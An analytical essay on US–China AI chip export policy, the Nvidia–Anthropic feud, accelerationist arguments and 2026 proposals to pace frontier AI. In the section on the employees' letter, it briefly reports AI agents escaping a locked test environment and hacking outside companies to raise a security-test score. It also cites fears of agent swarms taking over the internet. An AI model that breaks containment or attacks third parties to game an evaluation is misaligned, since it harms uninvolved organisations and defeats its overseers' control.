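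Anthropic had asked for limits on this kind of remote access in May. The same rule formally repealed the Biden-era system of worldwide chip quotas, which Anthropic had wanted to strengthen but the administration had already stopped enforcing. The US still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new curbs are among the threats to the two countries' détente.

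Beijing's reluctance to import chips is a problem for both sides' arguments. Nvidia and Sacks wanted to keep China dependent, which is impossible if China won't take the chips. Within days of the H200 announcement, Sacks said China was rejecting them because it wanted independence, but the administration still went ahead with the new rule in January. Anthropic has to explain why a government short of computing power would leave 600,000 chips in a warehouse. Beijing may care more about building its own industry than about reaching AGI first, or it may have expected its companies to keep getting chips through smuggling and remote access.

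### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia seems to have an obvious interest in selling chips to China, but its size depends on the measure. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024 and 7.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. Asianet Newsable calls this a collapse, but by its own figures annual sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, while sales elsewhere grew faster. In the quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping, licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2 per cent of its revenue of $115.8 billion.

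Controls may cost Nvidia little in the short run, because it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Kress replied that the rule would not reduce total revenue, since other customers were waiting. If she is right, Nvidia's main stake in China is long-term. Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, and a strong Huawei could eventually take customers from Nvidia in other countries.

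Anthropic sells no chips, so chip controls don't reduce its sales, but they do hinder Chinese developers that offer cheaper models. They may also leave more chips for American buyers, a supply that the H200 rule's condition on production capacity was meant to protect. Export controls on AI models, however, can hurt Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers until the department relented, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

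The two companies also do business with each other. In November 2025 Nvidia announced that Anthropic would use its systems at scale for the first time, starting with one gigawatt of computing capacity, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Before that, Anthropic had mostly relied on chips from Amazon and Google, so it risked less by opposing Nvidia. Anthropic kept calling for tighter controls after the deal, which is mild evidence that its position is not just convenient, though Nvidia would be reluctant to punish such a large customer.

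### What Anthropic gave up in China

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to any company more than half owned by firms based there, wherever it operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the change on the grounds that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help intelligence services. It does not state how much money Anthropic would lose.

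That figure came from an unnamed Anthropic executive, who told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) repeats the estimate without confirming it. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Dario Amodei said publicly that the company had forgone "several hundred million dollars". He was trying to show that Anthropic was loyal to American interests, so he had a reason to choose the larger-sounding phrase.

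Nobody outside the company appears to have verified either version. Anthropic has since filed accounts for its stock market listing, but accounts don't show the sales a company refused. To estimate those, an outsider would need the customer list from before the ban and would have to guess how much those customers would have kept spending. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience in China, told AFP in an article carried by Dawn that the immediate commercial effect "may be modest", since Chinese groups were already choosing local AI.

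Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion at the time. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the company gave up 4 to 6 per cent of its revenue, a larger share than Nvidia gave up when it stopped shipping Hopper chips. That would be a costly signal, but the ban also served Anthropic's business. Anthropic said Chinese-owned customers might distil its models to improve their own and then compete with American companies, so refusing them protected its products as well as the country. The ban is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the lost revenue alone would suggest.

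### How the two sides accuse each other

The quarrel became public in spring 2025, when Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and said America could not "manipulate regulators" to win in AI. The remark implied that Anthropic wanted the government to hold back its competitors. Chinese customs officers did find processors in a prosthetic baby bump in 2022, but those processors were for ordinary computers, not AI.

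In June 2025 Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI was so dangerous and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". That October, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that would burden smaller companies. He was talking mainly about state AI laws, not chips.

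Anthropic has mostly criticized the arguments for exports, not the motives of the people making them. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *2028*, Anthropic praises Nvidia first among the companies that gave democracies their lead in chips. It questions only the motives of Chinese officials and state media, who it thinks call export controls futile to influence Washington. Anthropic may be holding back out of politeness to Nvidia, which is its supplier and investor. Others have been more direct about Sacks. In November 2025, the New York Times reported that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while making AI policy. He denied using his office to benefit himself.

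### How well does self-interest predict the positions?

Self-interest predicts most of the companies' positions correctly.

| Who | Main interest | Predicted position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Allow sales to China | Lobbied for sales |
| AMD | Sells competing chips | Allow sales to China | Sought licences to sell |
| Anthropic | Competes with Chinese models | Tighten controls | Asked for tighter controls |
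| OpenAI | Competes with Chinese models | Tighten controls | Asked for controls, but Sam Altman later doubted they would work |
| Microsoft | Buys chips for its data centres | Put American buyers first | Backed a 2025 bill to do so |
| John Moolenaar, Republican congressman | Good relations with Trump | Accept Trump's decisions | Opposed the return of H20 sales |

Altman is a partial exception. In August 2025 he said he doubted that export controls alone could hold China back, since it might build its own factories or find another way around them. Controls help OpenAI against Chinese competitors, so a purely self-interested executive would have had little reason to question them. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, risked angering a president from his own party by supporting export controls. Like him, many supporters of the controls have no AI models to sell, though a politician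 can also gain from looking tough on China.

Some Chinese executives have spoken against their country's apparent interest. Calling the chip controls useless would help Beijing if it wants Washington to lift them, yet Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge". He also dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency, which undercuts the main argument for selling. But he may have been trying to persuade Beijing to let his company import more.

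Self-interest is much worse at predicting how hard a company will push for a chip policy than which policy it will favor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the same Chinese developers, but Anthropic has campaigned harder for export controls and turned away more customers to support its position. OpenAI cut off access from within China in 2024 but did not match Anthropic's later ban on Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere. Sincere belief could explain the difference, but so could marketing, since Anthropic sells itself as the more responsible company.

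### Why the split cannot show who is sincere

Nvidia's leaders would favour exports if they cared only about profit, but also if they sincerely believed that exports keep China dependent. Anthropic's leaders would likewise favour controls under either motive, so the companies' positions alone do little to show whether they are strategic or sincere. In the invented figures used earlier, a strategic company has a 95 per cent chance of taking the profitable side and a sincere one has an 80 per cent chance. Suppose that each company is equally likely to be strategic or sincere, independently of the other. Before anyone looks at their positions, there is a 25 per cent chance that both are strategic, a 25 per cent chance that both are sincere and a 50 per cent chance that one is strategic and the other sincere. Learning that both took the profitable side changes these to about 29, 21 and 50 per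 cent.

The leaders' careers could also explain their positions. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 largely because they worried about powerful AI, and people with that worry tend to want a long lead over China. Huang has spent thirty years persuading developers to adopt Nvidia's chip platform, and people with that kind of career tend to think that platforms decide who wins. Either belief may also be the product of motivated reasoning.

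At most one of the two companies can be right about how a particular sale affects the American lead, but knowing which one is right would not show which is sincere. Their positions would reveal more about their motives if their interests changed. Nvidia's forecasts no longer include licensed Hopper sales to China, and its next chief executive will have to decide whether to keep arguing for them. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about future rules that could stop it serving customers linked to China. If the government relaxed its controls and such customers became worth billions, continuing to refuse them would cost Anthropic far more than it did in 2025.

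## Would ideological accelerationists want speed without a rival?

Nvidia and Anthropic both profit from the chip policies they favour, so their positions reveal little about their beliefs. Ideological accelerationists are easier to judge in one respect, because they have published long explanations of why they want speed. Readers can check whether those reasons depend on competition with China.

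### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 the pseudonymous Twitter user Beff Jezos announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Several people replied asking what on earth it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of a start-up that designs AI chips.

That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous user, set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a hypothesis in physics that matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings. They treat life as a product of this process and intelligence and markets as continuations of it, and conclude that people should help civilisation grow and use more energy instead of holding it back. Even if the hypothesis is right about how matter behaves, it doesn't establish what people ought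 to want.

This reasoning doesn't depend on having a rival. It doesn't even favour the United States, since a fast-growing Chinese civilisation would capture energy just as well. The movement's first opponents were mostly other people in technology. In a March 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, Jezos recalled that the founders bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" (transcribed in diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). EAs, or effective altruists, belong to a charitable movement in which many people worry about an AI catastrophe.

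Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the defence contractor Palantir, introduces Verdon's movement as a response to people who oppose growth or fear AI, and says it aims at a cultural and technological renaissance "in the West". The movement's arguments from physics can't explain that preference for the West.

### Andreessen's case for speed

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about and that AI will multiply that intelligence. He expects a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster economic growth and new medicines. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders would make fewer mistakes. He calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation".

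He then discusses five fears about AI and rejects four: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that it will help criminals and hostile governments, but thinks existing laws and AI-based defences can deal with that. He presents China's ambitions last, as the greatest risk, just before a five-part plan.

| Proposal | Reason he gives | Does it need China? |
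|---|---|---|
| Let big AI companies build as fast as they can, without protection from competitors | Society gets the most from their technology | No |
| Let start-ups do the same, with no government help | Competition improves everyone's products | No |
| Put no regulatory barriers on open-source AI | Students and people without money can use it | No |
| Have governments and companies use AI for defence | It offsets misuse, and may help with disease and climate | No |
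| Use companies, scientists and governments together to make Western AI dominant | It stops China from dominating | Yes |

Without the passage on China, the essay would lose its last proposal and some of its urgency, but the reasons for the other four proposals would remain. China mainly changes the role Andreessen gives government. He wants the state to leave start-ups alone, yet he would use its "full power" against China.

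Andreessen (2023) goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources have limits. He also claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder.

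This last claim comes close to answering the counterfactual test. If China verifiably stopped its AI work and the United States did too, patients would still die waiting for the cures Andreessen expects, so he would have to condemn a pause by both countries as strongly as a pause by one.

Andreessen's conclusion depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives on average, more than it lost. Andreessen leaves out this second figure because he considers the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a superstitious handwave". His disagreement with safety advocates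 is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and it could exist even if China were not a rival.

### Where China enters, and for whom

The political scientist Drezner writes in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* that Andreessen's manifesto has one paragraph on international relations. In it, Andreessen says that America and its allies should be strong and that economic, cultural and military strength all come from technology. He also warns that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. This is a general form of the race argument, but he could remove it without weakening his arguments about growth or cures.

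China is more prominent in Andreessen's June essay than in his manifesto. He wrote the essay partly for Washington, and said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived there, as Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). A strategic advocate would likely stress China more to that audience than to fellow technologists. But the manifesto covers all technology, from nuclear power to vaccines, so he also had less reason to discuss Chinese AI in it.

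An interview with Andreessen at a summit that his firm, a16z, held in Washington in early 2024 suggests that he does not always bring up China when he discusses AI. In the interview, transcribed in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why open-source AI mattered for national security. Andreessen replied that public code is safer because more people look for its flaws. He discussed China only when Cowen asked which countries would gain power. He predicted a world with two leading powers but said he would prefer three, with Europe as the third. When Cowen asked how to tell whether things were going well, Andreessen named productivity and economic growth.

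The firm's reasons for supporting open-source AI have also changed more than its position. In 2023 Andreessen cited students and competition, and in the Cowen interview he cited software security. In a16z's *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (April 2026), his partner Ben Horowitz said the Biden administration's preference for closed models had let Chinese developers lead in open-source AI. The firm already supported open models before it gave this reason, and it invests in companies that make them, including France's Mistral. However, Chinese open models had become much stronger since 2023, so Horowitz may have been responding to that change.

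### What Andreessen said about Washington

In July 2023, several weeks after the essay came out, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he could have two very different conversations about AI with the "exact same person" in Washington. The first was about a government that hated technology companies and wanted to damage them, and how the companies could fix that. In the second, once China came up, officials said that American AI and American companies had to succeed, as Mollman reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (2023).

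Critics often quote this as a confession. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* cites it in arguing that the industry uses the race to avoid regulation. The article reports that officials moved away from supporting AI regulation, but in the remarks Mollman quotes, Andreessen spoke of hostility to technology companies in general. His own wording is in one way more awkward for him than the article's account, because he presents China as the solution to a problem companies had with the government.

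The remark proves that Andreessen knew the argument worked and suggests that the officials' positions depended on China, but it does not show whether his own did. Anyone who sincerely feared China and talked to officials about it would have noticed the same change. He also described the change to a very large audience, which would be strange if the argument were a trick he wanted to keep using. In the same conversation, he warned that China was selling surveillance systems to foreign leaders who wanted to control their populations, and called the contest with China more important than the domestic debates.

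There is better evidence that Andreessen will use a China argument without wanting the policy it implies. In March 2024 he wrote that American AI laboratories had the security of "Swiss cheese" and that the government must therefore nationalise OpenAI immediately. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports that he then clarified that he did not want this. He was mocking Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's secrecy, by taking the comparison with nuclear weapons to its conclusion. This is a legitimate way to argue, and the laboratories may well have been easy to steal from. But Aschenbrenner started from the same worry about spies and asked for tighter security, while Andreessen used it to support openness, which he already favoured.

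### Alex Karp puts the nation first

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, instead treats technology as a means to national strength. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Zamiska complain that talented engineers build apps for sharing photographs and delivering food when they could be working for the military. According to Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025), they object that such products may improve daily life but do little for national security. Andreessen would count a better delivery app as progress, while Karp would consider it partly a waste.

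Karp's case would therefore weaken much more if the United States had no rivals. He would have little reason to call engineers away from consumer products, and a slower pace would be less dangerous. China's withdrawal alone would not have this effect, though, because he also worries about other adversaries, such as Russia.

Karp has a financial interest, since Palantir sells software to the military he wants to strengthen. Before its shares began trading in 2020, the company told investors it would not sell to the Chinese Communist Party. This fits his stated beliefs, but the promise probably gave up little business. Beijing was unlikely to buy sensitive software from a company that the CIA had helped to finance, and American agencies might have stopped buying it if Beijing had. Karp passes the counterfactual test if judged by his stated beliefs, but his company's interests match them so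 closely that his public conduct offers little evidence of which motivates him.

### David Sacks's convictions and investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March 2026, has all three motives. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks believes any federal regulation would harm innovation, hurt American technology companies and delay the benefits of AI. Sacks also thinks the US is in a potentially existential race with China and that regulation could cause it to lose.

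If China dropped out of the AI race, he would still have other reasons to oppose regulation. When he lobbied against the order that Trump postponed in May 2026, he reportedly warned that a later administration could make the order's voluntary tests compulsory. Someone who dislikes regulation would worry about that even without a rival. But his chip policy, which aims to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, makes sense only because China is a competitor. The race argument may therefore be a real reason for his export policy, though he may not need it to oppose regulation.

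The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in AI-related companies that his policies could help. According to two ethics waivers the White House had given him, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, he had sold or was selling most of the assets concerned. His public filings did not give the exact value of his remaining investments or the dates of his sales, so outsiders could not work out whether he had profited from his decisions.

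Sacks's spokeswoman said the claim that he had a conflict of interest was false. She said he had followed the rules, that the government's ethics office had determined which kinds of AI investment he should sell, and that the job had cost him money. Sacks said the newspaper had made a new accusation each time he disproved one.

The count of 449 companies is broad, because many ordinary software companies now advertise themselves as AI companies. A long-serving venture capitalist would hold hundreds of such stakes whatever he thought of China, so the number barely helps to identify his motive. It is more relevant to whether he should have been making the policy, since a sincere person can still have a conflict of interest. If he did lose money by taking the job, that would show he wanted influence, but he could have wanted it to oppose regulation, beat China or help his industry.

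### Bootleggers and Baptists

An alliance can combine strong convictions and commercial motives even when no single member has both. The economist Bruce Yandle, who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. His example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competitors. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. This could work even if the two groups never met and the Baptists were honest about their reasons.

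The bootleggers can also influence the form a rule takes. In the late 1970s the American government in effect required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to keep customers from switching to low-sulphur western coal. Switching would often have been a cheaper way to cut pollution.

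Andreessen applied the idea to AI safety in his June 2023 essay, using national Prohibition as his historical example. His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and that they use sincere reformers as "cover".

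Andreessen adds that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading fear about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". For one example of people paid to attack AI, he links to a Stanford report. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objects that the report also found many benefits. Jacobs also points out that Andreessen questions other people's motives but never his own, although he will become richer if AI succeeds. By the standard Andreessen sets for safety researchers, an investor who publishes essays against fear of AI is probably a bootlegger too. But profit alone is weak evidence of motive, so the standard is poor in both cases.

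Yandle's model also fits an alliance that wants fewer rules. In the race debate, security hawks can be the Baptists, because they fear Chinese power and many own no AI companies. Investors can be the bootleggers, because they profit when a state law fails, whether or not its failure makes the country safer. Some people belong to both groups. Responsible Statecraft cites Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national commission on AI and later founded a company to make attack drones for Ukraine.

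The hawks and investors can be told apart where their interests conflict. Many hawks want strict chip controls and expensive security at AI laboratories, which some investors and companies resist, but both groups can agree on removing a safety law. If Washington keeps adopting the profitable parts of the hawks' programme and dropping the costly ones, the investors are probably shaping the policy, however sincere the hawks are. The record so far is mixed, because the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips imposed a cost on American companies.

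Andreessen also writes that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments should be answered on their merits. Critics of the alliance he belongs to should likewise answer its arguments, not just attack its motives.

### Do open ideologues deceive anyone?

Critics who call the race argument a cover usually imply that someone is hiding something. The title of Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* alludes to Leo Strauss, a philosopher who thought that earlier writers had hidden their real teaching from most readers. Andreessen, by contrast, has published thousands of words about growth and markets under his own name. The article calls his creed and those of Elon Musk and Peter Thiel self-serving and hypocritical, but not held entirely in bad faith.

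One defence of ideologues who are open about their views is that persuasion normally involves choosing reasons that matter to the listener. Someone who wants a railway because she loves trains can tell a mayor that it will create jobs, provided she believes it will. A senator who cares about China and not about the far future of civilisation has good reason to ask how a law would affect China. A true answer is useful to the senator, who can easily find out what else the speaker believes.

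Few officials have time to read a manifesto before a meeting. An official who hears only about China may assume that the speaker would support a safety rule if the threat receded, and may treat the speaker as an expert on the threat. But an ideologue who would want the same speed without that threat has less reason to check whether the claims about China are accurate, because his position does not depend on them.

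In 1997 the philosopher John Rawls wrote that people could properly argue from beliefs they did not share, as long as they said so openly and were not trying to manipulate anyone. By that rule, a libertarian could tell a hawk, "I would oppose this law anyway, but you should oppose it because of China." An advocate who asserts the danger in his own name, as Andreessen does, cannot use that disclaimer. To argue properly, he has to believe what he says.

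By this standard, the evidence that Andreessen deceives people is weak. He may well believe that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of AI, and in the two 2023 essays he does not offer to slow down if China also does. But his published reasons strongly suggest that he would want speed even without a rival, so the race argument adds to his case but is not its basis. An official hoping to negotiate limits on AI with Beijing should therefore not count on his support, even if China agreed to the same limits and kept to them.

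## How did race advocates respond when a slowdown was proposed?

Andreessen's essays only suggest how he would react if China agreed to slow down. In 2026, people inside the AI companies proposed ways to slow down, and leading race advocates had to respond. Their responses are a rough version of the counterfactual test, because someone who says "we cannot slow down because China will not" should welcome a slowdown that China joins and both sides can verify.

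The proposals were only a partial test of motives, because a sincere advocate could have refused for several reasons. China had not agreed to slow down, and nobody had a proven way to measure how fast a country was improving its AI. The more detailed of the two proposals also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, which made Beijing less likely to accept it.

### The employees' letter

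On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask for the slowdown itself yet. According to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they worried most that companies might soon automate AI research, which would affect the speed of progress in ways nobody can predict well.

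akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 entries, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. So did two people who had worked on AI policy in the White House: Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden and now consults for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's "Winning the Race" plan and now works for OpenAI. Their signatures suggest that people can help to write race policy and still want the option of a slower pace, though both now have ties to companies that endorsed the letter.

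OpenAI's endorsement committed it to very little. The company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a security test. Altman sounded more worried than the company's statement did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying after the hack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

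### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown now. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. And he feared that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

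1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

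Anthropic committed only to the first step. Under the terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. Infobae points out that this would let outsiders see what Anthropic does but would not slow the company down.

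The third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles.

Amodei wanted the United States to stay ahead during a slowdown. He wrote that companies could pace development "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment. Americans who object to slowing down only because they fear losing to China should find this plan easier to accept than an equal pause, though Chinese officials should find it harder.

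Other critics doubt the reason for this condition. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, the United States might not be able to control it either. The newsletter ChinAI had already called Anthropic's views on China a dogma, held with more confidence than the facts support.

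### How each leader replied

| Who | Reply | Reason reported | Does the reason depend on China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed and promised to admit evaluators | Society needs time to adapt | No |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None | Unclear |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Expressed support | None | Unclear |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Meta had delayed a model itself | No |
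| President Trump | Refused | The winner of the race wins everything, and fear of AI is a "hoax" | Partly |
| House Speaker Mike Johnson | Opposed a moratorium | The country would lose its edge over China | Yes |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Stressed the race but pursued talks | If China led, "nothing else would matter" | Yes |
| Chinese commerce ministry | Rejected the essay | It repeated Cold War thinking | Not applicable |

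Three of the executives supported Amodei within two days, but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything. An executive who did not want a slowdown could also have agreed with little risk, because the plan needed help from a president who had hesitated even over voluntary testing in May.

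Zuckerberg's answer is the most striking, given his 2018 warning to the Senate. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's own caution as a reason the industry did not need a general slowdown. This argument would apply equally if China had no AI industry. It would also suit a company that is behind Anthropic and OpenAI and hopes to catch up.

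Trump's slogan about winning is a race argument, but he also called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. If the danger were a hoax, the United States would gain nothing by slowing down, even if China did the same. His reported remarks therefore suggest that he might refuse even a verified deal, though he often states positions in public that he later bargains away. Altman tried to start the bargaining with the line "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho," which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

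Speaker Johnson objected to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. Amodei's essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so Johnson's objection doesn't show what he would think of a slower pace, with or without China. Supporters of Trump's position outside government made the wider argument against a slowdown. Leavy (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the president's instincts were right.

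David Sacks also replied to the essay. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of that week, the speakers discussed his reply, asking whether product liability could replace regulation and how many cancer cures would be lost to an eighteen-month pause. Neither question has much to do with China. This fits his earlier record of using the race to justify his chip policy while opposing regulation for other reasons.

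### Why a sincere advocate might refuse

Someone who fears China may reject a joint slowdown because they expect China to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each country scores 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose both countries race if there is no deal, and China would secretly break a deal with probability *p*. Signing is then worth 3 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than the 2 from racing only if *p* is below one-third.

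Someone who thinks coming second would mean subjugation might score that outcome at −10 instead of 0. Signing is then worth 3 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is better than 2 only if the chance of cheating is below about 8 per cent. A person who takes the race argument more seriously should therefore demand better verification, so a refusal to sign can indicate sincerity.

Fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect. If a mutual race is so dangerous that it scores 0 instead of 2, the same person should sign as long as the chance of cheating is below about 23 per cent. Trump and Amodei may disagree less about China than about how bad a mutual race would be. Both say a Chinese lead would be terrible, but only Amodei thinks a race could be nearly as bad.

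A slowdown would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's speed limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Satellites could be used to count the missiles that SALT limited, but not to measure how fast an AI system is improving. From outside, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks just like one that is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. On ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

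The newspaper also applies a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause. In the model, two countries weigh the gap between them, the prize for winning, the cost of losing control and the chance that there is no prize. Depending on these values, both may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear being cheated. In another case, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The newspaper thinks Amodei's plan assumes this case. The model predicts that the sprint ends if the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more for a slowdown than export controls, but the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data.

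Advocates who worry about cheating could support research on how to detect it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes develop the technical means together. Such research would cost little compared with a slowdown and would not commit anyone to one. An advocate who uses cheating only as an excuse for speed would have a reason to avoid the research, because good verification would remove that excuse. Supporting it would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a general statement in favour of safety, and a sincere advocate would find it hard to explain opposing it.

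*America First*, by mtslive, suggests that the United States might not need a deal to slow down if it is the only country able to produce a frontier model. The case for coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake it. Some people argue both that China is far behind and that any American slowdown would let it win, and they need to explain how large a lead would be large enough to allow a slowdown. Aschenbrenner at least gave an answer when he proposed using part of a healthy lead for about six months of safety work.

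### The US–China talks

According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. This was before either Amodei or the employees made their proposals. Bessent said at the time that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", particularly about keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Both governments want to keep the models from such groups, regardless of their views on the race.

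The first US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reports that the two sides then agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI. In an 11 November speech reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said that each side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

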